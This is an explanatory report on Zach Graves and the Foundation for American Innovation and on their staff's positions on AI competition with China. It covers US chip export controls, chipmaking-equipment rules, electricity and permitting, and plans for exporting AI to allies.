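# Zach Graves and the Foundation for American Innovation on AI Competition with China and Chip Export Controls

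## Zach Graves, his think tank and the chip rules under debate

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology think tank on the American right, based near the Capitol in Washington, DC. Zach Graves is its president and chief executive. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and several of FAI's staff have testified and written about how tight those restrictions should be. Graves's colleagues have written nearly all of FAI's work on chips.

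### From Lincoln Network to FAI

FAI started in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the names Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network. It began by running events. When it took its present name in April 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation (2023) recalled that its original goal was to bring together Washington and Silicon Valley, "two worlds that often misunderstand each other". *Foundation for American Innovation*, the Hewlett Foundation's page about a $245,000 grant from 2019, describes early work to improve Congress's expertise in science and technology. FAI's current "About" page lists its fields as technology and statecraft, frontier AI, governance, energy and infrastructure, and science.

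The Foundation for American Innovation's revenue grew from just over $500,000 in its first operating year to $5 million in 2024 and around $20 million in 2025, according to *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026), though the last figure is preliminary and unaudited. AI is among its four largest programs by funding. By January 2026, FAI had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows. In FAI's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025*, Graves told supporters that "the scrappy outsider phase is over" and that headcount had nearly tripled in a year.

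FAI also reaches officials directly through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, a part-time course for people who already work in policy in Washington. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2025* describes the first round, which began in mid-2025 with 20 fellows and ran for six weeks. Its sessions covered energy, national security and "compute governance" (the use of computing power as a policy tool). Later rounds run for eight weeks, and the third was under way by mid-2026. Graves wrote in FAI's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* that two members of the first group went on to AI jobs at the White House.

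FAI Action, a separate body for lobbying on energy and AI, followed in March 2026. Graves announced it in FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026*. The two are separate because US tax law limits how much a charity such as FAI may lobby. FAI Action belongs to a class of nonprofit that may lobby much more freely but cannot offer donors a charitable deduction. The influence of these efforts is hard to judge from outside because the tallies of policy wins come mostly from FAI's own letters to its supporters.

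### Graves's career and what he has written

Graves came to technology policy through free-market think tanks. He was manager of new media at the Cato Institute, then founded and directed the R Street Institute's technology program, according to R Street's *Zach Graves*. He joined Lincoln Network as head of policy and succeeded Garrett Johnson as executive director around April 2022, which he mentions in the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023). His quarterly letters give his title as president and CEO from the third quarter of 2025. His degrees are in philosophy and in aesthetics and politics.

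Graves specializes in how Congress learns about technology. The Institute for Progress' *Zachary Graves* describes his research and advocacy on Congress's scientific and technical capacity. Graves is treasurer of the board at the institute, which is another innovation think tank in Washington. He also sits on a science and technology advisory board for the Government Accountability Office, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. As of late October 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Zach Graves* listed four recent articles, on House rules, the Office of Technology Assessment (a defunct advisory agency of Congress), pest control technology and the appointment of a colleague.

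None of that is about chips. On AI more broadly, Graves co-wrote a piece on federal energy financing with Jeremy Harrell and Drew Bond, wrote a post with his colleague Max Bodach against the government's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic, and helped lead an open letter on the screening of synthetic DNA. Web searches found no signed essay by Graves on chip export controls, and his letters to supporters from mid-2025 to mid-2026, which list the staff's publications at length, do not mention one, though one may still exist.

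Graves comes closest to stating a position on chip controls in his letter for the third quarter of 2025. He counts the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 AI strategy, as progress for FAI because it reflected recommendations by members of the team. His examples include stronger controls on advanced AI chips and on chipmaking. As chief executive, he is presenting these controls to donors as a success, so he presumably does not oppose them. But he is relaying an analysis by Samuel Hammond and makes no argument of his own, so the passage does not show that he has a detailed view on which chips China should be able to buy.

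### Who writes about chips, and for whom they speak

Hammond, FAI's director of AI policy and chief economist, is the central figure. He has written against several of the Trump administration's decisions to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell to China. Dean Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan while working at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and joined FAI as a senior fellow in the third quarter of 2025. In FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, Graves announced that Ball was leaving to become OpenAI's head of strategic futures and would stay on at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. Daniel King, a research fellow, works on export controls and electricity for data centers. Farrell Gregory, a non-resident fellow, writes about critical minerals and Chinese industrial policy.

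Under what FAI calls its open-voice policy, staff may hold their own views, endorse positions and contradict one another in public, provided that this is consistent with FAI's "work, values, and mission". FAI also says that it "generally does not take positions as an institution". There is therefore usually no FAI position on chip exports. Hammond and Ball each have their own position, and a paper by two colleagues represents only the views of those two.

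Even that reading needs some care, because FAI also publishes outsiders. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, University College London and the research group GovAI wrote its 2026 strategy for exporting American AI. FAI's name on a cover therefore shows that someone there thought the paper worth publishing, and perhaps little more. But in his letters, Graves often writes of "our calls" and "FAI's work" when government policy goes the way he wants, which blurs the line that FAI's own policy draws. FAI Action may blur it further, because a lobbying group has to choose which bills to support.

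### Who pays

Foundations and other nonprofits gave 56 percent of FAI's funding in 2025, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. On revenue of about $20 million, the industry and venture capital share was roughly $6 million. FAI lists its corporate supporters together with its event sponsors and gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from the list whether a company funded a program or sponsored an event.

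Many of the names have a direct stake in the policies that FAI's writers discuss:

- Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Reflection AI develop AI models. Chinese developers compete with them, and the export rules limit the computing power those rivals can get.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power around the world. Rules on foreign data centers and on Chinese cloud customers affect whom they can serve. Amazon and Alphabet also design AI chips of their own.
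- Qualcomm designs chips and has large sales in China, so it is exposed both to US restrictions and to any Chinese retaliation.
- NRG Energy, Southern Company, Oklo, First Solar and Zanskar Geothermal produce power or the equipment for it, and would gain from faster construction of data centers and power plants.

Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from controls on AI chips, is not on the list. FAI also refuses gifts from foreign governments and from entities with substantial ties to China or any other country the US government classifies as an adversary.

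These interests conflict, and they are not evidence of why any writer holds a view. In late 2025, FAI's Luke Hogg published a study of American technology companies' complicity in Chinese surveillance and censorship. It included scorecards on eleven firms, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The study is some evidence against the idea that sponsors simply get what they pay for.

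### Chips, compute and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many multiplications and additions at the same time. A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, consists largely of such arithmetic, and an ordinary processor would take far too long to do it. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing power that AI developers use. They need it to train a model on data and again every time someone uses the model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

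Compute attracts policymakers because chips are physical goods from a handful of companies, so they are easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed across a border. Nvidia designs the best-known chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Talent, data and better algorithms also matter, and much of the case for controls depends on how far compute outweighs them.

An export control is a legal rule that forbids the sale of a listed good abroad or requires a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. A seller checks whether the product is on the control list, which for AI chips depends mainly on performance, and then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the seller applies to BIS. The outcome depends heavily on the standard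 of review. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason for approval, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each application against set conditions, with no default outcome. Changing the standard can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

Some export controls apply to a whole country, and others, known as entity-based controls, apply to named companies. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to foreign-made goods that contain US technology or are made using it, so exporting a chip made in Taiwan can require a US licence. Resale from one foreign country to another may also require one.

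### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted China's access to high-end chips, the means to build supercomputers and the equipment to make advanced chips at home. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called this the most expansive export control action in decades. The Biden administration kept tightening the controls and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Its last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have put restrictions and licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would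 not enforce the rule.

Policy on China itself changed several times. Nvidia had developed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the earlier limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales. It agreed to allow sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026. As part of the arrangement, the government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

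By then Beijing had also become an obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies but that China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began only in August. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, so it is unclear which government's policy, if either, caused it.

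A Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them in a data center abroad. In June 2026 Washington issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, but lawyers told Liu (2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*) that it was more a clarification than a new curb. The larger change came in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against using data centers in third countries to get around the controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule.

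That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centers. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. For comparison, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months.

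The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying American companies operating in those countries are exempt. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. As an "interim final" rule, it takes effect immediately, while BIS accepts public comments until 19 January 2027. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February, to obtain a licence to continue.

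## What the race with China means, and what to build and sell to win it

Samuel Hammond set out the case for treating AI as a contest with China in a 2024 essay for American Affairs, *The Scramble for AI Computing Power*. Parts of it have dated: its examples are GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 chip, and it cites forecasts that AI would rival most college-educated workers by about 2026. But the reasoning still runs through much of what FAI's writers say about China. It has four steps:

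1. AI brings economic and military power, and the first country to automate most human labor might stay ahead indefinitely.
2. Compute is the scarce input.
3. China is the one rival able to compete at that level.
4. The US should therefore enlarge its own supply of compute and limit China's.

The claim about compute rests on an argument about prices. Water is more useful than diamonds but costs less because it is plentiful. Hammond reasons that if AI makes skilled mental work plentiful, value will move to whatever is still scarce, which he takes to be advanced chips and the data centers that hold them. Training costs also grow exponentially with a model's capability, so each improvement takes far more computing than the last.

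Hammond was less certain than this outline suggests. His case for controls depended on AI being a winner-take-all technology. He also listed developments that could make the American lead in chips matter less, such as algorithms that run well on any hardware, and China's advantages in data collection and political coordination. If the US lost its lead, he expected the cause to be slow government rather than inferior technology.

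In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay for the same journal, Farrell Gregory and Hammond are blunter about China's ability to compete. They write that only the US and China can bring together talent, data, energy and compute on the scale frontier AI now requires.

### Three contests under one word

People who speak of an AI race may mean a contest to build the most capable model first, to put AI to use across the economy, or to supply it to other countries, and each contest calls for different policies. If capability decides the outcome, denying China chips matters a great deal, and a lead of a few months could be valuable. If use decides it, a cheap model that is nearly as good may be enough, and factories, trained workers and electricity matter more. If the goal is to win foreign customers, every refusal to sell makes that harder.

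Officials in Washington have moved between these meanings. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden came to fear that China would be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly any mental task. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

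Beijing mostly emphasizes using AI. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70 percent "deep integration" of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and does not mention AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Gregory and Hammond largely agree, though they think Beijing has not settled on a single approach and that party officials may be starting to take superintelligence seriously. They call the American focus on AGI incomplete and want the United States to emphasize adoption too, as China does.

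### Beijing sets the direction and provinces compete

Gregory and Hammond begin by contrasting the two governments. The US mostly leaves software alone but makes it slow to build anything physical, while China regulates algorithms closely and subsidizes data centers, compute and deployment.

The central government steers in three ways. It provides money, including a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) that requires provinces to contribute, which gives local officials a reason to show results. It also plans infrastructure. Under the 2022 program "Eastern Data, Western Computing", coastal cities send computing work to inland provinces with cheap power, so a startup in Shanghai can train a model in Inner Mongolia. Finally, ministries set standards and targets, such as a thousand industrial AI agents by 2027. Gregory and Hammond read these numbers as signs of what the government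 prioritizes.

Local officials work out the details, and because they win promotion by delivering visible achievements in favored sectors, they bid against one another for AI companies. Many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing's city government refunds 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute, so the subsidy also helps domestic chipmakers. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making its model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

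Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with no frontier AI company, has specialized in data centers because it has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate. Its more than fifty data centers have a combined AI capacity equal to only about 47,000 H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI controls at one site in Memphis. Gregory and Hammond attribute China's shortage of computing power partly to American export controls and partly to American companies' greater faith in scale.

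The system also wastes money. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. An article in War on the Rocks describes provinces that fund rival companies and price wars that destroy profits across the industry. It also argues that market forces drive China's progress as much as the state does.

Gregory and Hammond are not quite consistent about how much Beijing controls. They write that central planning forces provinces such as Guizhou to specialize, and later that the provinces found their roles without instructions. If cheap power and land were the main reason the provinces specialized, the US could get much of the benefit without a national plan by letting companies build where electricity is plentiful. Gregory and Hammond propose something close to this, with very large data centers on federal land in the West, near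 major power lines and fiber. They do not ask Washington to copy the vouchers.

They think the hardest step is going from clever software to physical production, where China has the advantage. FAI has since started a project on robotics. Drayson reports in *Updates from the AI Team* that the project's first paper concluded that the US is not competitive in making industrial robots, but that Japan and Europe are, and that most components are available outside China. An allied supply chain is therefore still possible.

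### How long a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition isn't a race because it has no finish line. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so the leader's progress helps those behind. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson don't expect lasting economic dominance either, because customers can switch between models fairly easily.

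Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions. Countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. This helps Hammond, because his argument is about chips and data centers, which are much closer to lithography than to a published algorithm. Arbel and Tokson even accept that a lasting lead may come from chip design, data centers and power generation. They mainly object to using the race as a reason to skip ordinary regulation.

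A larger disagreement remains over how much a short lead is worth. Hammond wrote in 2024 that if AGI-like systems are possible this decade, even a modest setback to China's compute could be decisive. Arbel and Tokson consider whether AI will improve itself and so compound its owner's lead, but they expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. Gregory and Hammond don't answer them directly in their essay. They concede that China could offset an American lead at the frontier by using AI more widely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first country to build such systems wins everything.

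The gap between the two countries' models was modest in the first half of 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" and that American models were clearly ahead in reasoning, coding and long tasks. In the Brookings discussion in June, the former White House official R. David Edelman said estimates ranged from three to 18 months.

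That is a small gap given the difference in spending. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. Chan attributes the small gap to more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chan agrees that the compute shortage has slowed Chinese labs, but they have found more ways around it than one would expect from counting chips.

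China does better on adoption. Many of its companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Edelman said some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their discomfort, because the models cost about 5 percent as much. Gregory and Hammond see this as a familiar pattern, since China became an industrial rival by selling good enough products very cheaply.

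Edelman also suspects that people in Washington often use the race to justify positions they already hold. Transformer gives examples of OpenAI and a Meta-funded group citing China to argue for lighter regulation. OpenAI and Meta both support FAI, but their interest in the argument does not make it wrong.

### Electricity, permits and loans

FAI argues that companies can build data centers faster than the grid can expand to power them. In *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (2026), Daniel King and Sam Roland, then a research fellow at FAI, write that a company can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but connecting it to the grid takes four to five years, and new transmission lines often take seven to twelve. They expect data centers' electricity use to triple by 2030, to between 400 and 600 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 to 12 percent of American demand. Chan cites an International Energy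 Agency estimate of 426 terawatt-hours, near the low end of that range.

King and Roland blame permits, connection procedures and planning rules designed for slow growth more than any technical limit. A data center that cannot get a connection may build its own power plant. It then doesn't help pay for the shared grid, so other customers pay more. In the region run by PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, the price of keeping generating capacity available rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025, which added about $20 a month to bills in affected areas.

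Their proposals are addressed to the states, a federal regulator and Congress:

- States should make data centers commit to a minimum level of demand and post collateral, as Virginia does, so that households do not pay for lines built for a project that never opens.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, should penalize late connection studies, encourage automated processing and require grid operators to consider cheaper upgrades to existing lines first.
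- Congress should let FERC approve nationally important lines when states block them, exempt upgrades along existing routes from full environmental review, and merge duplicate reviews.

King and Roland think the federal changes matter most. The House passed one permitting bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, but the Senate had not yet passed it when King and Roland wrote in February 2026.

In C3 News Mag's *How to unleash American energy dominance financing*, first published in December 2025, Graves, Jeremy Harrell and Drew Bond ask how to "win the AI race with American power". They endorse an Energy Department program that can guarantee up to $250 billion in loans through 2028 for power generation, transmission and critical minerals. They argue that private lenders will not take on the risk of cost overruns and delays on new nuclear plants, while China and Russia finance reactors abroad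 to gain influence. They cite federal loans for new reactors and for restarting the Three Mile Island plant.

A loan guarantee makes a project easier to finance by moving part of the risk of default to taxpayers, a cost that the three authors hardly discuss. It doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection. So the plan complements King and Roland's but can't replace it, and new reactors are unlikely to help with a shortage that data centers face now.

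China adds generating capacity much faster than the US. Chan says it added over 540 gigawatts in 2025, and as much as the entire American grid in four years. Arbel and Tokson say it added that much in 2024 alone, which cannot be right if Chan's figures are. The 2025 figure somewhat overstates China's gain, because about 80 percent of the additions were solar and wind, which produce at full capacity only part of the time. Power is also of limited use to a country without enough chips, as Guizhou shows. But if China obtained the chips, it could probably power them sooner than the US could.

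An earlier comparison needs more caution. TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), an automated summary of an April 2025 interview, reports Hammond as saying that China added 446 gigawatts in the previous year while the US added nothing on net. The Chinese figure is plausible compared with Chan's for 2025, but the American one is doubtful and may be a muddled reference to the long period of flat electricity demand that King and Roland describe. Neither is an official statistic. According to the same summary, Hammond suggested using $600 billion in tariff revenue to build 200 small reactors from a standard design, which works out at $3 billion each. He was only floating the idea, and he added that nuclear power does not pay without substantial government backing.

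### Selling the American stack to allies

Building at home does not by itself win foreign customers. In February 2026, FAI published *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, by four outside researchers, Anton Leicht, Sam Winter-Levy, Sarosh Nagar and Liam Patell. The paper sets out a plan to make the US the default supplier of the whole AI stack (chips, cloud services, models and applications) before China can offer a credible alternative.

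The four authors do not expect market forces to be enough. Buyers may not know what AI will be worth to them, sellers struggle to coordinate and to finance projects in poorer countries, and companies may prefer the most lucrative customers to the most strategic ones. They therefore want the government to focus on treaty allies and on "swing states" in the Global South. The government would help exporters form consortia, use diplomats to find customers and resolve worries about sovereignty, and take on some of the financial risk.

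The Trump administration already has an American AI Exports Program, announced in July 2025. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that it was still at an early stage a year later. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* calls the program's funds modest and warns that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. According to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, selling a full package has a strategic benefit because it encourages countries that buy American hardware to run American models on it, when they might otherwise choose Chinese ones. But companies do not usually build infrastructure for particular applications, so industry may not want to sell this way.

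Allies need to get AI from somewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana built for Anthropic. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), also published by FAI, Leicht and Dean Ball argue that these "middle powers" should stop trying to win a race to build frontier models and enter the one still open to them, which is adapting their governments and economies to AI made elsewhere.

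That leaves them dependent on the supplier. In *Import Imperatives*, a companion essay to the export plan, Leicht warns that the seller might raise prices, throttle access when compute runs short, or cut the country off. Leicht advises governments to negotiate national agreements that trade data center capacity for guaranteed access to models, to spread their purchases among several providers, and to keep a weaker model from a trusted ally in reserve. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but following it limits how entrenched the American stack can become.

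### Exporting widely while denying China

Selling to Japan and refusing to sell to China are compatible in principle. The South China Morning Post reported that members of a consortium in the export program cannot come from "countries of concern" or be controlled by them. Controls may even help allies. Hammond noted in 2024 that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, and as long as that holds, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot sell in China to other buyers.

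Selling American hardware to countries that deal with both sides could give China more compute, unless Washington also controls who rents it. Gregory and Hammond point out that Chinese cloud companies make up for their shortage at home partly by using data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to control such rentals, and it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia and Brazil, two of the swing states that the Institute for Progress names. Washington is thus trying to win these governments as customers while treating their countries as places where China could gain access to chips.

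Its exemption for qualifying American companies is a partial solution, because Amazon or Microsoft can build in Indonesia and keep control of the chips. Indonesia gets computing power and the US keeps its safeguards, but Indonesia gains little independence. Edelman reports that dependence on American companies was a main source of anxiety among European officials at the Munich Security Conference, who worried that Washington might one day apply export controls to a service their own companies rely on.

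## Which chips and chipmaking machines to keep from China

In May 2024 Hammond took the existing limits on finished chips as given and asked Congress to fund their enforcement. *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition* (Hammond 2024) urged an appropriations subcommittee to give BIS the full $223.4 million it had requested for fiscal year 2025, an increase of about 24 percent. According to a House committee report that Hammond cited, BIS had only one Mandarin speaker in 2023, and it had since hired a second. Annual licence requests had doubled to 40,000 in ten years, and BIS agents were enforcing the rules with what amounted to "Google searches and giant spreadsheets".

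Hammond also expected the job to get harder. BIS had based its limit on the performance density (roughly, computing performance per unit of chip area) of the best AI chips of 2022 and 2023. A fixed limit like this may catch only a few flagship products at first, but after a few years most new AI chips exceed it. The rule therefore denies China more each year, and BIS has more chips to track. Forecasters expected production of Nvidia's H100 alone to triple in 2024. If smugglers keep diverting one chip in a hundred, they will get three times as many when production triples.

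The prediction that the controls would become more constraining depended on the government keeping the limit unchanged. But in January 2026, BIS moved the H200, which is far above the limit, to case-by-case review. The warning about enforcement has proved more accurate.

### Two bills on finished chips

By August 2026 Hammond was asking for new laws. He signed a letter to the House Republican leaders with Chris Griswold of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm. FAI posted the letter on its website as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). The signers wanted the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 to include three export control bills. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might stall on their own.

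The signers object even to legal chip sales because American and allied buyers cannot get enough advanced chips, and each chip sold to China worsens that shortage while adding to China's supply. They also cite reports that a Chinese developer trained the Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. These reports are a better argument for enforcement than for a wider ban, since selling Blackwell chips to China was already illegal.

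The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the current limits on the most advanced chips into law, so a president could no longer lift them by having BIS change a rule. Sales of other advanced chips could go ahead only if they neither helped an adversary's military nor reduced American supply. Castro (2026) explains in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that Congress would also get advance notice of proposed sales and could block them by joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so stopping a sale the White House wanted would usually take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

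To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies where an advanced chip is. One way to do this is to time the chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes five thousandths of a second, the chip must be within about 750 kilometers of the server. This works only once the chip is switched on and connected. Chips still in their boxes send no reply, which gives inspectors a reason to visit but doesn't tell them where the chips are.

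### From named companies to a whole country

Keeping chips from China achieves less if China can make its own. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China. Chinese chipmakers therefore rely on the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which also come almost entirely from ASML. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee that Huawei and other Chinese firms need these machines for every AI chip they make and for high-bandwidth memory.

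In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy* (2026), Daniel King and Hammond attribute the gap to differences between American and allied law. American companies generally cannot sell chipmaking equipment to Chinese chip factories or service it there. Their Dutch and Japanese competitors often can, because the Netherlands reviews sales case by case and Japan requires a licence but imposes no embargo. The two allies also adopted their controls nine to eleven months after the United States did, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile.

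Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would make three changes:

- It would ban sales of the most critical equipment, including DUV immersion machines, to anyone in China.
- It would put every facility of five Chinese companies (Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) under restrictions that also cover repairs, software updates and technical help.
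- It would give the Commerce and State Departments 150 days to get allies to adopt equivalent controls. If they failed, Commerce would have to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which would cover most allied equipment because it contains American technology.

Ball illustrates the first change with an ASML machine called the NXT:1980i. Suppose a Chinese company that is on no blacklist wants to buy one to make 28-nanometer chips, an older type found in many everyday products. The same machine can make 7-nanometer chips, which are advanced enough to fall under US controls. Dutch officials check the buyer and the stated purpose, find nothing wrong and approve the sale. The buyer then stores the machine or moves it to an advanced production line. If US officials find out, they can blacklist that company, but another company can place the next order.

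Under a country-wide ban, ASML could not sell the machine to any company in China, even one that really did want to make 28-nanometer chips. Ball questioned whether the US should mind that, but left the decision to the subcommittee. Shortages of older chips disrupted car production during the pandemic, and a country that dominated their supply could cause such shortages on purpose.

A sales ban does not affect machines already in China. These need regular maintenance, so the servicing restrictions may have a faster effect than the ban.

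King and Hammond do not discuss the risk that Chinese buyers could stockpile before the deadline. The bill allows a 90-day waiver if talks with allies are making progress, which brings the maximum delay to 240 days, or about eight months. That is nearly as long as the gap they blame for earlier stockpiling, and this time buyers would know exactly what they were about to lose. The deadline is still better than diplomacy with no end date.

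Ball also worries that American and allied firms can still legally sell China some parts, including a few used in EUV machines. Chinese companies can use these parts to build their own equipment, and a ban on complete machines would make the parts more valuable to them.

### How far ahead the United States is

King and Hammond write that the chip controls have been "effective to date". They put the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. They also estimate that Chinese companies hold only about 5 percent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold over the past few years.

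The two figures for China differ because the 15 percent is a share of all AI compute, which presumably includes older chips and weaker Chinese ones, while the 5 percent covers only leading chips that were sold recently and that Chinese companies control. King and Hammond conclude that the American lead will probably grow, because China's share of the total should move closer to its share of recent sales as older hardware goes out of use. But they define neither measure precisely, and the 5 percent probably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It could also leave out smuggled chips if they are still recorded as foreign-owned.

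These shares also do not show that export controls produced the lead. King and Hammond give no earlier share for comparison, and American companies also spend far more on data centers. The controls may account for part of that spending gap, since Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell them, but it is hard to say how much.

For the third figure, on Chinese production, King and Hammond cite reports that Huawei is making 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which they put at less than 1 percent of the output of US-designed chips after adjusting for quality. That would require US-designed output equivalent to more than 75 million Ascend chips. That is more than 15 million chips if the average American design does five times the work of an Ascend, or more than 7.5 million if it does ten times the work. The result depends heavily on the quality adjustment, and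 it covers only one Huawei product rather than everything China makes.

King and Hammond end by saying that the current controls are "not getting the job done", which seems to contradict "effective to date". Both can be true if "effective to date" refers to how much compute China has now and "not getting the job done" refers to its ability to make chips later. To support the second claim, they cite SMIC's progress toward chips more advanced than 7 nanometers and CXMT's rapid growth in high-bandwidth memory. But if Huawei's output is below 1 percent of the American total, the existing limits on equipment, though leaky, must be holding back production as well. The case for the MATCH Act is a forecast that Chinese production will rise quickly unless the rules change. New factories take years to reach full output, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Still, King and Hammond do not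 estimate how much sooner China would catch up without the bill.

### The cost of denial

Ball is as firm as Hammond about restricting chipmaking machines. He told Congress that American toolmakers lose sales in China while Japanese competitors such as Tokyo Electron sell equivalent tools there, and called this "the worst of both worlds". If diplomacy does not work soon, he too would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

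Ball is more guarded about controls on finished chips. He warned that they could deprive Nvidia and its rival AMD of their worldwide base of software and developers, which he considers the foundation of their lead. If Chinese developers cannot get Nvidia's chips, they will write software for Huawei's, which will make Huawei's chips easier to sell in other countries. Ball did not say that this risk outweighs the benefit of the controls, and he had helped draft the AI Action Plan, which calls for denying advanced compute to adversaries. Hammond's August letter does not mention the risk.

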